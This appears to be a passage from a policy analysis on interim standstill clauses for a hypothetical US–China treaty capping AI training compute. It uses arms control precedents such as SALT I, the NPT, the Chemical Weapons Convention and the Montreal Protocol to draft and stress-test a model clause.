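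Negotiators may also fear that a second agreement will delay the first. The 1972 standstill took only two weeks from the Soviet offer to the American reply because its prohibitions came from texts that were nearly complete. But borrowing prohibitions is easy only if the treaty's limits can sensibly apply from the first day. Suppose one country's largest developer is halfway through a training run above the cap when negotiators finish the text. If they relied on Article 18, they could sign without settling whether the run may continue. A standstill would require them to decide, which could prolong the talks. At the recent rate, the largest training run would grow by about 14 percent with each month of delay.

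The strongest practical objection concerns states that do not sign. If the United States and China hold back for twenty months, developers elsewhere can catch up, and companies from the two countries can move work abroad. How much this matters depends on how far behind the others are. A developer whose largest run was 10^25 FLOP at signature would need about 17 months to reach the cap at fivefold annual growth, so a short standstill gives away little. The signatories could also make their restraint conditional on that of certain other states. This reply is weaker over a long gap. It also creates a new risk, because a government that wanted to escape could point to an ambiguous run in a third country and claim that the condition had failed. (Article 18 leaves non-signatories just as free. An explicit cap simply makes the difference larger.)

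Another objection is democratic. An executive that gets its limits at signature may lose interest in ratification, and the legislature may have little left to decide. The United States and Cuba signed a maritime boundary agreement in 1977 and have applied it provisionally since 1978 because the Senate has never approved it. The International Law Commission mentions commodity agreements that never entered into force but that states continued to apply provisionally past the agreements' own end date. A cap on the largest companies in the American economy should not wait half a century for legislative approval, even if a fishing boundary can do so without much harm.

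An expiry date is the usual answer. The early provisions of the European arms treaty ran for 12 months unless all the signatories agreed to extend them. In Switzerland, provisional application ends if the government does not submit a draft decree on the treaty to parliament within six months, as Rydberg notes. Both rules force somebody to act, though neither guarantees ratification. But 12 months would have covered the gap between signature and entry into force for only three of the seven arms control treaties compared earlier, and the European treaty took nearly two years to enter into force. With a fixed date, developers would also know exactly when to have their chips ready. If the standstill ended on 1 December with the Senate still debating, a company could start an enormous training run on 2 December. Requiring a new decision every six months would reduce this danger but not remove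 it.

Finally, a list of forbidden acts may suggest that everything else is allowed. If a standstill covers only training runs and open-weight releases, a government that hides chips before the treaty enters into force can argue that the negotiators considered interim conduct and chose not to restrict concealment. This argument should fail legally, because Article 18 still protects the treaty as a whole. Drafters can also add a sentence saying that their list does not limit the Article 18 duty, but a court or a rival government would still know that they left concealment out.

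In the SALT I negotiations, for example, the United States wanted to ban intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers and the Soviet Union did not, so the American delegation withdrew the proposal. It then declared that the United States would regard deploying such missiles as "inconsistent with the objectives" of the interim agreement. After the two sides failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, it made a similar statement about missiles much larger than the existing light ones. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was too large by the American standard. US officials complained but accepted that the deployment broke no rule, because the Soviet Union had never agreed to that standard.

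This suggests limiting explicit commitments to conduct that both governments can define and are willing to give up, such as training runs above an agreed size. If the negotiators have tried and failed to agree on something, such as research into training methods, mentioning it in a unilateral statement will probably not help and may leave a record of the failure that the other government can quote. It may be better to leave such conduct to Article 18, despite its vagueness.

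### Shortening the gap instead

Governments could avoid much of this by bringing the treaty into force quickly. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, they took a few months to negotiate a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. States adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October.

This was possible because the convention needed the consent of only three states, took effect 30 days after the third consented, and let states that had no need for domestic approval consent by signing. The drafters did not rely on speed alone, since other states could declare that they would apply the convention provisionally. The main duty was also easy to accept after Chernobyl, because a state had only to warn others about an accident that might send radiation across its borders.

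An AI treaty could copy these clauses without getting the same result, because the first few states to consent might have no frontier developers, as with Miotti's draft. The United States did not ratify the notification convention until 1988. Requiring both the United States and China to consent first would prevent the treaty from entering into force without them, but entry into force would again depend on how quickly the US Senate acts. States might be able to bring a treaty on reporting AI incidents into force quickly and follow it with a slower one on training limits. The standstill would then matter for the second treaty.

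The two governments could also seek domestic approval after negotiators agreed on the text but before anyone signed, then sign and bind themselves on the same day. This would eliminate the gap between signature and entry into force, but approval would take just as long, and neither country would owe even the Article 18 duty in the meantime. Any developer could use those months to finish its training runs unless the governments exchanged standstill commitments when they agreed on the text.

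A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in slightly less than the month the notification convention took to enter into force. Even a treaty that entered into force as fast as any in the nuclear age would therefore need some agreement about what its signatories could do in the meantime.

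## Writing the interim clause

Governments that choose a standstill must also decide what it covers. Suppose that in February 2027 the United States and China announce negotiations on the hypothetical treaty, with its training cap of 10^26 FLOP, and sign it on 1 June.

An interim clause for that treaty could consist of eleven short paragraphs. The wording here is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. It uses "will" instead of "shall", which suits a political commitment. Much the same text could bind both countries if it used "shall" and had a US statute to support it.

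### Freezing irreversible acts first

Applying the whole treaty from signature would be expensive. Each government would need inspectors, a register of clusters and laws to support both before its legislature had approved the treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips and then wait for approval, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

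A narrower clause would stop only acts that the treaty could not reverse on its first day. These are training runs above the cap, publication of dangerous models, and the destruction of records that inspectors will later need. Companies could still buy chips, serve customers and train smaller models.

The few developers planning runs above 10^26 FLOP would bear most of the burden, and part of it would be delay. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, a developer that postponed a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a year could get the same result with about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the treaty collapsed, the developer could still do the run at a lower cost.

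The narrow clause would still let a state expand a cluster from 100,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents before entry into force, which would cut the time for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP from five months to seven weeks. Its researchers could also keep improving their methods. Both would make it easier to break out of the treaty later. Negotiators accepted a similar gap in the 1963 test ban, which left out underground nuclear tests. Scher and colleagues attribute this omission to the difficulty of detecting them.

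### Who is bound, and from when

> 1. From the day both the United States and China have signed the Treaty, each will observe this clause. Any other signatory may declare that it will do the same.
>
> 2. Neither government will carry out, order, fund or license an act listed in paragraph 3. Each will use its existing legal powers to stop its companies from doing so, wherever they train, and will ask its legislature within 30 days for any further powers it needs.

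Paragraph 1 delays restraint until both the United States and China have signed. Under the simplest alternative, each state's restraint would begin when it signed. If the United States signed on 1 June and China on 1 July, a Chinese developer with 100,000 H100 chips could then complete a run of 10^26 FLOP between the two dates while its American competitors waited.

Drafters could also make restraint conditional on a longer list of states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required ratification by three named states, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, and by forty others (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). A longer list would reassure governments that worry about being overtaken, but it would let the slowest signatory decide when restraint began. Two named states are enough to cover most frontier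 developers.

In paragraph 2, signatories promise less about companies than about governments because an American president cannot promise more without Congress. A Chinese negotiator would notice the difference, but the 30-day deadline at least gives China an early sign of whether the White House intends to ask Congress for the missing authority.

### What stops at signature

> 3. The acts are: (a) training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP; (b) publishing the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, unless both governments agree that publishing them is safe; and (c) destroying or falsifying records of chip purchases or training runs.
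>
> 4. All computation used to train a model is added together, including any used to train an earlier model from which it takes its parameters, regardless of pauses between runs or where the chips are. A model that passed 10^26 FLOP before 1 January 2027 may receive up to 10^25 FLOP of further training in total.

The ban on publication needs a substitute for the treaty's test for dangerous capabilities, because that test may not exist by 1 June. If governments relied on developers' own tests, a developer in a hurry would be judging its own model. A limit on training compute is cruder but easier to apply. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still allow companies to publish models on the scale of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. It would also block some harmless large models, so paragraph 3(b) lets the two governments agree on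 exceptions.

Complying with paragraph 3(c) would cost almost nothing. If a company keeps its invoices and training logs, inspectors who arrive two years later can reconstruct much of what happened.

Paragraph 4 limits further training of old models to a tenth of the cap, the same proportion that Scher and colleagues use. The words "in total" close a loophole in their draft, which would allow a series of runs on one model to exceed that limit together.

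### Cut-off dates

A standstill can fail, so drafters also need to remove the incentive to build early, which they can do with a cut-off date. The treaty counts a state's models or chips as of a fixed day, and anything the state adds later earns it no exemption or larger share. Three major treaties used cut-off dates that fell before they were signed.

| Treaty | Signed | Cut-off | What the date decides |
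|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1 July 1968 | 1 January 1967 | Which states count as nuclear-weapon states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 1 January 1946 | Which production plants states must declare and destroy |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-depleting substances) | 16 September 1987 | Calendar year 1986 | How much each country may produce and consume |

Under the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before the cut-off date. Five states qualified, the last of them China, which first tested in 1964. Any country that tested later could join only as a non-nuclear state, which meant having no nuclear weapons. A late test therefore could not earn a country nuclear-weapon status under the treaty, but the date could not restrain countries that stayed out. India tested in 1974 and has never signed. South Africa built six bombs after the date and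 joined in 1991, only after dismantling them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's cutoff date is so early that it exempts almost no production facilities. According to OPCW, the organization that administers the convention, these include any equipment and buildings designed, constructed or used to make chemical weapons at any time since 1 January 1946. Article I, in a copy published by the University of Oslo, requires each party to destroy its facilities. A plant completed between signature in 1993 and entry into force in 1997 would therefore have been a wasted investment. According to OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, states also had to name each plant's owners and operators since 1946, which made it harder to hide a plant's history by selling it. Scher and colleagues report that states have declared 97 facilities and verifiably destroyed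 most of them.

The Montreal Protocol is a closer model for a growing industry. It limited each country's consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons to its 1986 level from July 1989, falling to 80 percent of that level in 1993 and 50 percent in 1998 (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Because the baseline was 1986, a company could not raise its country's allowance by expanding its output in 1988.

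The negotiators wrote one exception, with the Soviet Union's five-year plan in mind. A country could add the output of an unfinished plant to its 1986 figure if the plant was under construction or contract before the protocol was signed and national legislation had provided for it before 1987. The plant had to be finished by the end of 1990, and the extra output could not raise the country's annual consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

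The protocol also shows what happens when a baseline depends on future consumption. Developing countries could delay compliance by ten years, and their baseline would then be the lower of their average consumption in 1995–97 and 0.3 kilograms per person. Until 1997, a country below the 0.3-kilogram limit could increase its allowance by consuming more.

### Applying a date to models and chips

In the hypothetical treaty, 1 January 2027 would be a useful cut-off. It falls before the two governments announce their talks, so developers could not rush to finish work before it. If the governments instead announced in February that the cut-off would be 1 June, developers would have four months to finish as much as they could.

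The cut-off, rather than entry into force, would separate old models from new ones. A developer could keep using a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP that it finished in 2026, but would have to delete or seal one of the same size finished in April 2027. It could seal the model by storing it in encrypted form, for example, with each government holding part of the key. Inspectors could not prove that no other copy existed. But the developer could no longer sell the model openly, since competitors and customers would notice, which would remove most of the commercial reason to train it. A government that wanted a large model for secret military use would lose much less.

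The date would also determine which country keeps an advantage. If China had no model as large as Grok 4 by 1 January 2027, it could never lawfully match that scale, and its negotiators would want something in return. As in the bargain over the *Mutsu*, they might ask for a matching exception, such as permission to train one model of the same size under American observation.

Chips are harder because the industry grows so fast. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a limit fixed at the level of 1 January 2027 would require owners to shut down 60 percent of it a year later. Neither government would accept that, but they could agree on a rate of growth from the baseline.

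Suppose a country with one million H100-equivalents on 1 January 2027 is allowed 2.5 million a year later. If it has 2.8 million, the extra 300,000 are subtracted from the following year's allowance. A company could still buy chips early for business reasons, but its country would not gain a larger share.

Governments would also have to agree on how many chips each country had at the cut-off. The Montreal Protocol gave each party three months to report its 1986 data and accepted "best possible estimates" where it had none. Estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. A baseline would give China a reason to declare these chips, because any it left out would not count toward its allowance. But it would also give both countries as much reason to exaggerate, so they would need to support their figures with invoices or serial numbers.

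### Runs and orders under way

> 5. A run that began before 1 January 2027 may continue to the size listed for it in the annex if it ends by 31 August 2027. If any other run has passed 10^26 FLOP since 1 January 2027, the developer will stop it at signature and seal the model.
>
> 6. Companies may take delivery of the chips they have ordered. If the Treaty or a later agreement limits chips, each country's stock on 1 January 2027 will be the baseline.
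>
> 7. Companies may offer hosted models if they can withdraw them within 24 hours.

The exception in paragraph 5 follows the Montreal Protocol's conditions for unfinished plants. The run must have begun before the date, have its size listed, and finish by a deadline. Suppose a developer began a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 December 2026 with 60,000 H100-equivalents. The run would take eight months, so it would be three-quarters finished at signature and end around 1 August. Letting it finish would be a concession to the developer's country. To make the concession harder to abuse, the two governments could require records from 2026 that show the run's planned size.

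The alternatives are to stop every training run at signature or to let every run finish. Stopping them all is simpler, but it would give a government a reason to delay signing if its largest company had nearly finished a run. Letting them all finish would encourage developers to start runs during the negotiations.

Sealing a model that a company trained lawfully in March would be harsh, and American companies would probably ask for compensation. Scher and colleagues expect the US government to pay if it uses eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, to centralize chips. Sealing would also need a statute. Both governments could reduce such disputes by announcing in February that any run begun since 1 January might have to stop.

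Paragraph 6 lets chip deliveries continue, because canceling them would cost billions of dollars and achieve little that a baseline could not. The order for 300,000 H100-equivalents would go ahead. Drafters more worried about chips could limit deliveries to orders placed before signature, but that would barely affect companies with several years of existing orders and would put other companies at a disadvantage.

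Hosted models can also stay available, since their owners can withdraw them. The 24-hour condition in paragraph 7 is realistic, because Anthropic disabled two models within a day in June 2026. Miotti's draft treaty would go further by requiring governments to rehearse such withdrawals regularly.

### Notices and questions

> 8. Each government will send lists of its large clusters to the other by the dates in the annex. It will also give 14 days' notice of any training run above 10^25 FLOP, with the run's site, start date, planned size and expected end.
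>
> 9. If either government asks about a possible breach, the other will acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. The developer will pause the run in question until its government answers. Neither government may require more than three such pauses in six months.

Paragraph 8 requires four facts about a run. Scher and colleagues would require far more, including all the training code and data. Companies would fiercely oppose this in a treaty, and no government could arrange it within weeks of signature. The four facts reveal little about how a developer trains its models, but they would still be useful because a failure to give notice is easier to prove than the size of a run.

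The deadlines in paragraph 9 also come from Scher and colleagues, who shortened the time allowed for an answer from the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days to five. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a data center with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could still perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in five days, so the clause needs a pause as well as a deadline.

Governments might also be tempted to abuse pauses. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, five idle days would waste $24 million, and a government could harass a rival company by asking one question after another. Limiting the number of pauses reduces this danger, but a state that used its three pauses on weak evidence would have none left when it found something serious.

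### Preparing the inspectors

Signatories can start building the organization that will check compliance before the treaty enters into force. When states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, they also set up a preparatory commission, which began work in The Hague the next month. Its staff wrote inspection manuals, tested equipment and trained inspectors. The permanent organization could therefore start work on 29 April 1997, the day the convention entered into force.

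The signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty went further. In November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, they set up a commission to build a worldwide network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. More than 300 now operate, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the treaty may never enter into force, and until it does, inspectors cannot visit suspected test sites under its terms.

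An AI commission would be closer to the chemical one. Distant sensors can detect the shock waves a nuclear explosion sends through the ground, but a training run produces nothing comparable for them to measure. Before entry into force, the commission would mostly collect declarations, train people and test equipment at sites whose owners agreed. The United States and China could establish it by a resolution on the day of signature, though Congress would have to approve the American share of its budget.

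| Day | What the commission could complete |
|---|---|
| 10 | An exchange of lists of sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| 40 | An exchange of lists of sites above 10,000 |
| 60 | A trial of power meters at one data center in each country, and a rehearsal in which each government has a developer stop a run |
| 90 | Lists of sites above 1,000, chip stocks on 1 January 2027, rules for counting FLOP and a first version of the test for dangerous capabilities |

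The first two dates follow a staged timetable that Scher and colleagues suggest for the period after entry into force. They expect data centers with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 to be fairly easy, but are unsure about those with 1,000. Each government could therefore check the early lists against its own satellite images, but would have to take most of the last list on trust.

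Scher and colleagues warn that a staged timetable gives states more opportunity to hide chips. One state could read the other's first list, work out what the other already knew, and leave everything else out of its own next list. To prevent this, each government could give the commission a digital fingerprint of its complete register on day 40, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the register before handing it over on day 90. The fingerprint would not reveal chips omitted from the register from the start.

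The trial at day 60 would show whether the method for recognizing training from power readings works at a real facility. The rehearsal, which Miotti's draft would make a treaty obligation, would show whether an official's order reaches the engineers who can stop a training run. Better monitoring will take much longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure mechanisms built into chips would take two to five years to develop.

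### How long it lasts

> 10. This clause lasts for six months, and the two governments may renew it for six months at a time. If they do not renew it, it ends 90 days later. Either government may leave on 90 days' written notice with reasons, or on 30 days' notice if a developer in a state outside this clause has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The clause ends when the Treaty enters into force.
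>
> 11. This clause does not limit either state's duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention or customary law. An act may defeat the Treaty's object and purpose even if this clause does not mention it.

Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving a full AI agreement, based on how fast a state outside it could catch up. The fastest frontier data center build so far took around four months, so a party would have time to respond to a newcomer that had just begun to build. Finke adds that four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile among the notice periods of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

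Notice of withdrawal from an interim clause mainly gives the remaining government time to prepare its own training run, since both governments already have the chips. Ninety days should be enough, and is close to the three months the NPT requires. A longer period would be hard to obtain, because a signatory can end its Article 18 duty without any notice.

If the clause is not renewed, it continues for 90 days instead of ending overnight. Finke points out that a fixed end date also lets everyone who wants the limits to lapse know when to lobby. Renewal every six months would give them two such dates a year.

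Paragraph 11 counters the argument that anything the list omits must be allowed, and it keeps the two commitments separate. Unlike the 1972 standstill, paragraph 10 would let a government give up its interim commitment while still intending to ratify, and its Article 18 duty would then continue.

### One side never ratifies

Suppose China ratifies on 1 September 2027 and the US Senate never votes. The two governments renew the clause in December 2027 and June 2028. On 1 December 2028 China refuses another renewal, so the clause ends on 1 March 2029.

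Paragraph 10 prevents the arrangement from continuing indefinitely without a decision and gives both countries three months' warning. It cannot make the Senate vote, and it leaves a serious problem for the day the restrictions end. If the chip stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be nearly five times as large in March 2029 as it was at signature. Developers could also apply 21 months of improvements in methods. The first unrestricted runs could therefore bring a much bigger jump than any the clause had prevented.

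To soften this, the governments could agree to raise the cap in steps after the clause ended, say to 3 × 10^26 FLOP for three months and then to 10^27. A government that had just walked away might not observe the steps. The cut-off date would also lose its deterrent effect. In theory the treaty could still enter into force years later and require developers to seal every large model trained since 1 January 2027. But companies and hospitals might depend on those models by then, so few developers would believe the threat.

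### A run is split below the cap

Suppose a developer with 300,000 H100-equivalents starts a run of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 July 2027. The run takes a little over nine days. After a short pause, the developer trains the same model again. By late August it has completed five runs, each below the cap, with a total of 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Paragraph 4 adds the runs together, so the developer breaks the clause early in the second run. It also has to give notice of all five runs under paragraph 8, and five notices from one site in two months would prompt questions. To avoid giving notice, it would have to divide the work into at least 48 pieces. Moving some pieces to other data centers would not help, because the count is per model.

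A more careful developer could instead train five separate models from scratch, then train a sixth on their answers. The sixth takes no parameters from the other five, so paragraph 4 does not add their training compute together. The sixth model would probably be weaker than a single model trained with all that compute, but stronger than the cap was meant to allow.

Drafters could count toward the cap the compute used to build any model whose answers a developer trains on. Read literally, this rule would put many ordinary models over the cap, because the internet is full of AI-written text. A narrower rule could cover only answers that the developer generates with its own models for training. Only the developer's logs would show whether it had done so, and the other government has no right to see them until inspectors arrive. The narrower rule therefore could not be verified before then, although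 paragraph 3(c) should preserve the logs for later.

### A non-signatory catches up

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, they expected the next country to need a couple of years to catch up. This suggests an interim clause is fairly safe for a year, but a determined newcomer could move faster.

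Suppose a company in a third state orders 100,000 H100-equivalents on 1 September 2027. If it matches the fastest construction time, its data center opens on 1 January 2028, and it completes a run of 10^26 FLOP by the end of the month. If it keeps training without a break, it reaches 5 × 10^26 FLOP in late May.

The best time to stop this is when the company orders the chips. The Montreal Protocol gave its parties a year to ban imports of the controlled substances from countries outside it. The parties could exempt an outside country if they found that it was following the rules and it had reported its data. The United States and China could likewise refuse to sell large numbers of chips to a state unless it observed the cap and declared its clusters. The model clause omits such a rule because American and Chinese export policies are too far apart to reconcile in a few paragraphs.

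If the company gets its chips anyway, the shorter notice in paragraph 10 limits the damage. Suppose the United States gives 30 days' notice on 1 February, once the company's run has passed the cap. An American developer with 300,000 H100-equivalents could begin its own run on 2 March and reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP around 20 April, five weeks before the company would. But by then the standstill would have ended, and three countries would be racing instead of two.

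The timing also depends on the newcomer having to build computing capacity first. A third state that already had 300,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks, perhaps before anyone outside knew it was under way.

The short notice period also needs a rule for establishing that a foreign run passed the cap. If the two governments must agree that it did, either can block the other's early exit. If each may decide for itself, a government that wants to leave only has to find a suspicious data center anywhere. The governments could ask the preparatory commission for an opinion within ten days, but it would have no access to the site. The drafters would probably have to let each government decide and require it to publish its evidence.
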